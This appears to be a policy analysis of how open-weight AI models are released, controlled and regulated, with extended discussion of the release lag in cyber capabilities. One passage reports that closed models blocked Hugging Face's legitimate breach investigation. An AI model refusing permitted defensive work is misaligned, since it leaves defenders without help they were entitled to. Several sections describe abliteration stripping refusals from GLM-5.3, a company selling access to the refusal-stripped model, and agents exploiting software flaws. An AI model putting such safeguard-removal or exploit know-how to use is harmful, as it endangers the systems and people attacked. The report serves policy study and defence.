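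Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss under its own rules and without outside oversight. They also object that the standard shifts as other models are released, because OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against models that were already available. They note that people have since made hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. Those versions don't show that OpenAI decided wrongly, since it assumed in its testing that someone would adapt the model.

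A more serious weakness is that a threshold binds only the company that adopts it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. One developer's restraint therefore protects the public only until another publishes an equally capable model.

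Outside auditors could make these decisions more reliable. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving them full access to a model, including the weights, so that they can modify it as an attacker would. It counts such audits and training data filtering among the most important techniques, based on the best guesses of its own technical staff. An audit only helps if the developer is willing to withhold a model that does badly.

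Government assessments can also come too late to influence a release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop exploits. The British and American institutes could test Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights because the company first offered the model as a hosted service, on July 16. The institutes published their assessment on July 23, and Moonshot published the weights four days later.

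### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group and watches how they use it before giving more people access. The developer can still change the safeguards or cancel the release until it publishes the weights. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14, 2026, while holding back the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

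During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers with a GLM model, and published a list of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 projects. Axios reports that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The weights were on Hugging Face by August 28, according to *GLM-5.3* on the German site KIberblick.

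The delay gave the maintainers of the affected software about two weeks' head start. Neither novices nor experts can exploit a repaired flaw, so the head start is potentially the most valuable effect of a staged release. But the list averages about nine flaws per project, volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and a repair protects only the users who install it. Neither Axios nor eWeek reports how many flaws were fixed before the weights came out.

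Z.ai also used the time to train the model to reject malicious requests, but the effect of that training did not last nearly as long. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that in early September, less than two weeks after the release, a company called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company runs the model itself and sells access, so even a novice can use the modified version. Abliteration does not offer the modified weights for download.

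The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

A developer could also share a model's weights with selected users without publishing them. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users with approved purposes, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases. This would exclude most amateurs at first, but each approved user would hold a complete copy, and a single leak would have the same effect as publication.

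### Websites that distribute the files

Hugging Face can already restrict who downloads a model. Its *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page that reproduces the application form for Z.ai's partners, requires visitors to log in and accept conditions. Someone then reviews each request by hand. This review would stop a novice with no plausible reason to apply, but a skilled criminal might invent a company or get the file from someone else. The restriction is also optional, and Z.ai made the GLM-5.3 weights available to everyone.

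Hugging Face can also take files down. By November 2026 it had removed one version of GLM-5.3 that was advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that month that others with similar descriptions were still available. This suggests that Hugging Face reacts to particular listings and does not systematically search for modified models, although a single removal is weak evidence of a general practice. A policy that depends on how people advertise their models is also easy to get around, because an uploader can post the same weights with a harmless description and people who know what to look for will still find them.

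Removal has to be quick to have much effect. In *GLM-5.3*, the Italian company Noze counted 94,403 downloads of the full model by September 2, and 441,348 of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. A few days later, Z.ai's model page, also titled *GLM-5.3*, listed 410,074 downloads of the full model. Many of these were probably repeat downloads by the same users, but even a few hundred independent copies would keep a model in circulation.

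The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless thinks that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, especially if the developer replaces it with a safer version that people prefer. Halting downloads would affect novices more than experts, because someone who looks only on the best-known site may give up when a model disappears from it, while a person with the right contacts can ask for a copy. Replacement works less well against people who want the old model because of its flaws.

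### Tracing modified copies

When a site removes a modified model, it also has to find the copies. In early September, Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 linked to three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Such links depend largely on uploaders naming the model they started from, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can omit it.

Developers and researchers are working on ways to trace a model's origin without relying on anyone's honesty. One is to compare the weights of two models and infer whether one descends from the other. Another is watermarking, which means hiding a pattern in the weights that should remain detectable after copying. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can defeat these techniques with some effort, but compares them to fingerprints, which help investigators even though careful criminals wear gloves. It expects the main obstacle to be getting distribution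 sites to adopt them.

Lin and colleagues used records of which models were derived from others to find thousands without proper safeguards, but there is no comparable evidence that tracing has prevented misuse. It might if sites used it to remove a model's copies along with the original. 10a Labs traced more than half of the copies it found to three accounts, so even a modest effort could make many of them harder for amateurs to find. However, a watermark identifies only the model, not the person using it.

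Tracing could also help establish who is responsible for a harmful version. Casper and colleagues observe that people often modify and redistribute an open-weight model many times, sometimes in several countries. One person may remove the model's refusals, another may compress the result, and a third may sell access to it. Without a record of who did what, investigators may struggle to decide whom to hold accountable.

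### Why large models leave a point of control

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in a computer's fast memory. The amount it needs is roughly:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Compressed models use fewer bits (binary digits) per parameter, which usually makes their answers somewhat worse. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed version. The table applies the same compression to Kimi K3 and compares both with a small model stored at 4 bits per parameter.

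| | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 2.3 | about 217 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.3 | about 805 GB |

An ordinary laptop can run the small model, so once users have downloaded it, they don't need any company's help to run it. Few people own a machine that can run the other two. Most people who want to use them have to rent computers or pay a company that already runs the model, and that company can refuse to serve them.

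A company that rents out computers knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it normally cannot see what a customer's model writes. A company that runs the model for customers processes every request and answer, so it has much the same control over users as the developer of a closed model.

Abliteration's service shows that a host can keep some restrictions on a model whose refusals it has removed. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company permits hacking because that is part of what it sells. Its co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media. Security firms do have this need, but a host could meet it by selling only to customers it has verified as security firms.

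The UK AI Security Institute recommends such identity checks, known as "know your customer". They would probably deter an amateur, who would have to give a real name or obtain a false identity. An organised group could get around them by setting up a company or using stolen accounts. Many visitors to Symantec's decoy server were already trying stolen passwords for AI services.

Screening customers achieves little if only some hosts do it. Seven companies were offering Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. If six of them had turned away suspicious customers, an amateur could have gone to the seventh. A government could require every host in its territory to screen customers, but people can also run the weights in other countries.

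### What licences require

Developers could in principle use licences to make hosts carry out these checks. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 has a condition of this kind, but it applies to very few companies. According to Noze's *GLM-5.3*, anyone may run, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, but a business that sells access to the model or to fine-tuning must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

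The condition therefore applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have lawyers, security staff and reputations to protect. A startup like Abliteration is presumably far below the limit, and the licence expressly allows it to make and sell modified versions. GLM-5.3-Flash is released under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition.

A stricter licence could forbid users from removing a model's refusals or require hosts to check their customers. It might influence established companies, which can be sued. It would do little to stop an anonymous user on a private machine, because the developer would have to discover the violation before it could sue. The alleged military use of Meta's models suggests that even large organisations may ignore licence terms.

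### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. They must document how they made the model, inform businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

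The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted, presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the European Commission can change without a new law. The provider must test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the original timetable, the Commission can fine providers who break these rules from August 2026.

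These duties could improve what a developer does before it publishes a model, but they cannot give the developer control afterwards. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps companies comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that use the model. The French developer Mistral, known for its open-weight models, reportedly committed to the code.

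The Act can also apply to people who modify a model. Under Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, reaching this limit would take about 2.3 million chip-hours and cost about $4.6 million. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the people who do it would not take on a provider's duties under this rule. The limit spares ordinary businesses that fine-tune models from heavy paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

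### American law

President Trump set out the current federal approach in an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence or permit before developers build or distribute a model.

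The order instead provides for secret tests and voluntary cooperation. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. By August 1, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

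The administration introduced the framework in August but kept much of it private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. Outsiders cannot judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

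The framework's most important feature for released models is that it exempts all open-source models, according to Gizmodo. Forkast adds that nothing in it restricts open models once they are public, though the administration has signalled that the exclusion could change as the technology advances. A closed model can therefore go through federal review before release, while an open-weight model with the same hacking ability does not. Because weights are difficult to recall once released, open-weight models would seem to need that review more.

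One argument for the exemption is that such rules could favour the dominant firms. Fortune reports that smaller and open-source developers worry about this, and that only a handful of companies attended the briefing where officials discussed the framework. A large company can spread the cost of testing over billions of dollars in revenue, while a university or a small developer may have to abandon a release. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid much of this problem, because most small developers' models would fall below it.

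Several states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws may reveal more about how large companies decide what to release, but they contain no general ban on publishing weights and do not restrict what an amateur can download.

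Congress could override some state laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily block certain state rules. The draft has no legal force, and if enacted, its effect on open-weight models would depend on what replaced the state rules.

Neither American nor European authorities can stop a developer abroad from releasing a model online. The strongest open-weight models in recent tests of computer intrusion came from Chinese companies, so China's rules may matter more. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities.

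### Between the model's answer and the harm

Some controls work whichever model a person has used. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse any that look suspicious. This could stop a novice who has a model's instructions but depends on suppliers for materials. An expert might find another supplier or make the material without one, so screening probably works best against novices, whom a released model is supposed to help most.

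Computer intrusion has no equivalent supplier, but defenders can repair flaws, use stronger passwords and watch their networks. The attackers in Unit 42's investigation exploited weak passwords and outdated software, and an organisation can fix both without knowing anything about AI. These measures are least effective against highly skilled attackers, who are better at finding unreported flaws.

Criminal law applies whether or not a model was involved. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, as Latham & Watkins note. The order relies on existing criminal statutes. The Wisconsin prosecution over AI-generated images of children shows that such laws can apply to someone who used an openly released model. Prosecution can deter an amateur who expects to be caught, but it has little effect on attackers in countries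 that will not extradite them.

### Which controls have evidence behind them

Developers and governments have adopted several of these controls without measuring whether they reduce misuse. In the table, a control "stops" someone if it would probably prevent them from using a capable model for harm, assuming no equally capable model is available without that control.

| Control | Stops a novice? | Stops an expert? | Evidence of effect |
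|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the weights | Often | Sometimes | Providers of closed models have found and banned abusers |
| Staged release | Until the weights are public | Until the weights are public | Z.ai listed flaws, but the number repaired in time is unknown |
| Filtering training data | Probably, for some biology | Slows them | Laboratory tests on small models |
| Removal from a website | Sometimes | No | One reported removal, with similar models still available |
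| Tracing copies | Not by itself | No | Researchers have found copies; no measured effect on misuse |
| Identity checks by hosts | If all hosts take part | Sometimes | No measured effect for open-weight models |
| Licences | Rarely | Rarely | An alleged violation with no effective remedy |
| Prosecution | Sometimes | Sometimes | Individual cases; the deterrent effect is unmeasured |

Two research agendas set out how to fill these gaps. The overview from the UK AI Security Institute covers safeguards inside the model, software released with it, and procedures such as audits and staged release. It also includes a checklist on how a developer has managed the risks of an open-weight release. If developers answered such questions publicly, outsiders could at least compare their decisions.

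Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, training methods, tests of tampering, staged release and model tracing. They leave out identity checks, licences and incident reporting because their subject is machine-learning research. Progress on all 16 would therefore not settle how to regulate hosts, which may be the most practical point of control for the largest models.

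Several of the problems concern whether promising results will hold for the models that developers release. Filtering worked well in some experiments on biology, but one study found it ineffective when OpenAI researchers applied it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, which developers often keep private. It is also unclear whether a model can acquire a dangerous ability by combining documents that are individually harmless and so pass the filter.

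The two agendas treat filters that developers ship with the weights differently. Casper and colleagues leave them off their list of problems because they are easy to turn off, while the UK AI Security Institute still expects them to protect against accidents and unsophisticated misusers. A filter could plausibly stop a novice who installs the developer's complete package and doesn't know how to change it, but not one who finds a version with the filter already removed. Nobody has measured how many novices would look for such a version.

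## How the risk changes as released models improve

The release lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. A developer's decision to withhold a model protects the public for longer when this lag is longer. During the lag, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for and fix flaws before criminals have the same abilities without supervision. Several organisations now try to measure the lag because a shorter one gives defenders less time.

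### How to measure release lag

Evaluators give open-weight and closed models the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight one, and compare the dates:

release lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at computer intrusion, in July 2026. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security to ones that usually take an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Kimi K3 also attacked, GLM-5.2 got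 about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

Other groups measured different things. CAISI (2026) estimated the general ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2's general ability and intrusion skills separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of intrusion ability from Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, fitted trend lines to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that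 open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Intrusion | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intrusion, short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Intrusion | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Intrusion | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Intrusion | 6 to 7 months |
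| Epoch AI | Average to October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | General | about 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| Mozilla | Trend to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Benchmark scores | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Benchmark scores | 177 days |

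### Why the estimates disagree

AISI's estimate of the lag in intrusion narrowed while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag widened. Both trends can be real, because a developer can improve one ability faster than the rest. GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general ability but only four in intrusion, and Z.ai then made its largest gains in intrusion through further training alone. Epoch AI's figure also changed by only one month, which could be because one or two releases came a few weeks later than usual.

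The timing of releases matters because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. If a model comes out four months behind and nothing better follows for three months, the best open-weight model will then be seven months behind. This may explain why the two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on October 23 that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. If Epoch AI counted back from October, those closed models date from late March to late April. That is four to five months before Z.ai published the weights, which would nearly match CAISI's estimate.

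A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the closed models were improving. If an open-weight model is 5 points behind on a test, the lag is six months if the best closed score had been rising by 10 points a year, but three months if it had been rising by 20. The lag can therefore shrink without open-weight models getting any closer to closed ones in ability. This may explain part of the narrowing that AISI found, since the institute observed rapid progress in closed models up to February 2026.

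Mozilla estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, partly because some open-weight developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones, a technique called distillation. Developers can catch up this way, but it is hard to see how they could pull far ahead. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report containing these estimates as partly advocacy.

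### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months implies that an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 4.2 months after Mythos Preview, and had published the weights by August 28, at 4.7 months. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the sudden improvement it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so this result was a test of whether the estimate would still hold.

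The estimate holds less well for other skills. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and building an exploit for it, and GLM-5.3 was much better at finding flaws. eWeek gives Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, a newer closed model from Anthropic. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but lower on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). In a six-hour test of exploit building, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Measured by flaw-finding alone, the lag had almost vanished by August, but the leading models all scored about 84% on that test, so it may no longer be hard enough to separate them.

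Results on long attacks give the least support. GLM-5.3 did much worse on Irregular's simulated attacks than the leading closed models did on similar ones. Those closed models were newer than Mythos Preview, so the comparison shows that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models of the autumn, but not whether it had caught up with those of April. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is compatible with a lag of up to eight months.

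Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had described the same pattern in April, arguing that open-weight models tend to keep pace with closed ones on key benchmarks but work less reliably as agents in varied situations. If so, a novice has to wait longer than an expert for a useful open-weight model, because the novice needs one that can carry out the whole attack, while an expert can take a single exploit and supply the rest.

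One model is also too little evidence to establish a typical lag. GLM-5.3 supports the narrower conclusion that limiting access to Mythos Preview delayed public access to one of its most worrying skills by less than five months.

### How better models change what novices can do

The most important of these changes for novices is probably that models can work for longer without help. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals and compared them with AI models on 291 tasks. Since 2024, the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months. The best models in the study managed tasks that take an expert about three hours. When the researchers let one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, process five times as much text, the length of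 task it could manage rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

Open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months in this study as well. Since that is also the doubling time, they could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. More generally:

open task length ÷ closed task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

Novices benefit when a model can work longer on its own, because the user has to solve the problem each time the model gets stuck. Suppose an attack takes 20 hours, and a novice has a 50% chance of solving each problem that stops the model, while an expert has a 90% chance. If the model gets stuck every three hours, the user has to solve six problems. If it gets stuck every ten hours, the user has to solve only one.

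| | Six interventions | One intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur's chance of success | 1.6% | 50% |
| Expert's chance of success | 53% | 90% |

The amateur gains more than the expert in this example, both proportionally and in percentage points. The example is generous to the model because it assumes that every problem is visible and nothing goes wrong between stops. But it shows why progress on long tasks could favour novices even if progress on single exploits does not.

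Generality is harder to assess, because most recent estimates of release lag cover either intrusion or overall ability. AISI states that its results do not support conclusions about other fields, and no cyber benchmark can measure how far open-weight models trail in practical biology. A plan that needs help with both chemistry and logistics is limited by the model's weaker subject, so a model four months behind in intrusion could be much further behind in the combination a novice needs.

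The price of using capable models has fallen sharply. AISI estimates that an attempt on its practice network with the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A budget of $1,000 would therefore buy 11 attempts with either Claude model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than an older, mid-range Claude model, and 840 attempts would achieve nothing if they all failed at the same step. Lower prices also do little to help an amateur who could already afford a few hundred dollars and was stuck for other reasons.

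Most of these comparisons assume that a company hosts the model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes in the format Moonshot published, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. Among models that people can run themselves, Mozilla scores the best that fits on one server at 52.6, 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip at 40, 23 points below. The lag for someone with a single chip is therefore longer than the four months that users of hosted models face. That single chip can also be data-centre equipment. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one of Nvidia's B300 chips but not on an ordinary home computer.

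This leaves hosts with some influence over novices for now, but the models that fit on cheap hardware are improving too. An amateur who can run only a small model privately will eventually be able to do with it what today requires a hosted model. The delay before such an amateur has a closed model's ability is the time until an open-weight model matches the closed one, plus the time until developers fit the same ability into a much smaller model.

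Little evidence suggests that refusals are harder to remove from stronger models. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by abliteration and that the altered model still performed most ordinary tasks. Abliteration often damages the largest models, so this result is notable, but one success by a well-equipped company does not show that the process has become easy.

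### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Better released models help people defend computers as well as attack them. On July 24, 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed an open letter in defence of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control the weights after release and modified versions are difficult to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find and repair more flaws than a few closed companies could. They add that closed models can also fail, or fall into the wrong hands, in ways outsiders cannot see.

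Many of the signatories sell, host or build on open-weight models, so they would lose business if governments restricted those models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days and has the opposite commercial interest. In his reply, which Anthropic published, he denies ever having wanted to ban open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because the ban would apply to legitimate businesses and criminals are unlikely to be among them. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in every country.

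Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about whether broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that attackers will have a strong advantage in biology. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

The disagreement depends largely on how long a defence takes compared with the release lag. If defenders start work when the closed model appears, and attackers can act as soon as an open-weight model matches it, then:

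period of exposure = time needed for defence − release lag

The period of exposure is zero if the defence is ready first. With a lag of four months, a company that can fix a flaw and deliver the update in two months is never exposed. If a vaccine takes two years, the population is exposed for 20 months, and a seven-month lag would reduce that only to 17. A delay before release can therefore protect software that people keep up to date, but biology needs other barriers, such as filtered training data or screening of DNA orders. Amodei's worry concerns future models, and novices' poor results in the laboratory suggest that attackers would also face delays.

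Defence can be slow in software too. When an open-source project publishes a repair, anyone can work out the flaw from the changed code, often before users have received the update. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The letter's argument that many teams will find more flaws is correct, but each published repair also helps attackers until the update reaches users. Projects could reduce this risk by delivering updates sooner.

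Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate its own breach after closed models had blocked the work, which supports the letter. An organisation under attack may have no time to apply for special access to a closed model. But the case shows only that defenders need models that will not refuse them, and developers of closed models could meet much of that need by approving security teams in advance. Hugging Face also employs experts, while the small online shops that agents broke into that autumn probably had nobody who could have used an open-weight model to defend them. If models make attacking easy for beginners before they make defending easy, the weakest targets will suffer most.

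### Lambert's forecast and his second thoughts

Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects, which signed the July letter. In autumn 2026 he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He expected more security incidents but no sudden change, and thought that people who had predicted unprecedented harm from current open-weight models would turn out to be wrong.

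*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", and a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. These events made Lambert nervous about his forecast, though he still largely stood by it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

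The October flaws are ambiguous evidence, because a large number of disclosures may mean that attackers have found more ways in, or that defenders with better tools are reporting and repairing flaws that had existed for years. Lambert takes the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. The number of successful attacks and the damage they cause would be better evidence than the number of disclosures, but even those figures would not show how many attackers had used open-weight models or lacked skill.

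GLM-5.3's release is also a poor test of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before defenders had done any of that work. The calm Lambert observed in September may therefore be partly due to the delay he thought unnecessary, although nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

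### Forecasts that events can settle

Lambert quotes Anthropic's warning from April that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, and by August similar exploit-building capabilities had. Also in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview. With GLM-5.3 they obtained a model close to it in exploit building, but Lambert had seen no disaster on that scale by the end of October. The head start makes this only a partial test of Wiblin's claim.

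Leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that nobody could still limit these abilities to well-meaning users. The intrusions that AI agents carried out in the autumn fit the forecast, particularly in their speed and number. It is much less certain that AI lowers barriers for unskilled attackers, because investigators knew so little about who many of the attackers were.

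The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, used a stricter test when it predicted an AI-driven security incident so severe that NATO or the United Nations would meet urgently about it. A scheduled debate, like the one the UN Security Council held in September 2025, presumably does not count. The test is easy to check, but diplomats might meet urgently over a modest attack on an important target and ignore a larger one spread over thousands of small businesses.

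Forecasts about terrorism will take longer to test. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The known cases mostly fit this forecast, since people used chatbots to help with familiar kinds of attack, but one unusually destructive AI-assisted attack would count heavily against it.

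The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI help may occur, by computer, biological or chemical means. Its authors include Stephen Casper, who led the study of open technical problems in open-weight models, and Antonia Jülich, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram. The predictions cannot be tested until such an attack happens, so years without one would not refute them. The autumn's intrusions do not settle them either, because the best-documented ones looked like espionage or theft rather than terrorism.

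Expert opinion is harder to check against events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. One expert called the spread of models capable of computer attacks or biological engineering a low-probability, high-impact risk, while another thought that dangerous AI capabilities were already causing severe harm. Another expected that, without stronger governance, AI help for novices with computer attacks and mass-casualty weapons would raise the chance of extreme outcomes. None of these comments names an event or a date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Later events cannot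 refute this statement, because it describes what the companies did not know at the time.

Even precise estimates can be nearly impossible to check when the event is rare. Righetti put the yearly probability of an epidemic from a small group's attack at 0.15% today and about 1% with substantial AI help. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% if the true figure is 0.15% and 90% if it is 1%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one, although the higher risk is more than six times the lower. Better evidence would have to come from earlier stages, for example from new laboratory trials with novices or a rise in foiled attempts.
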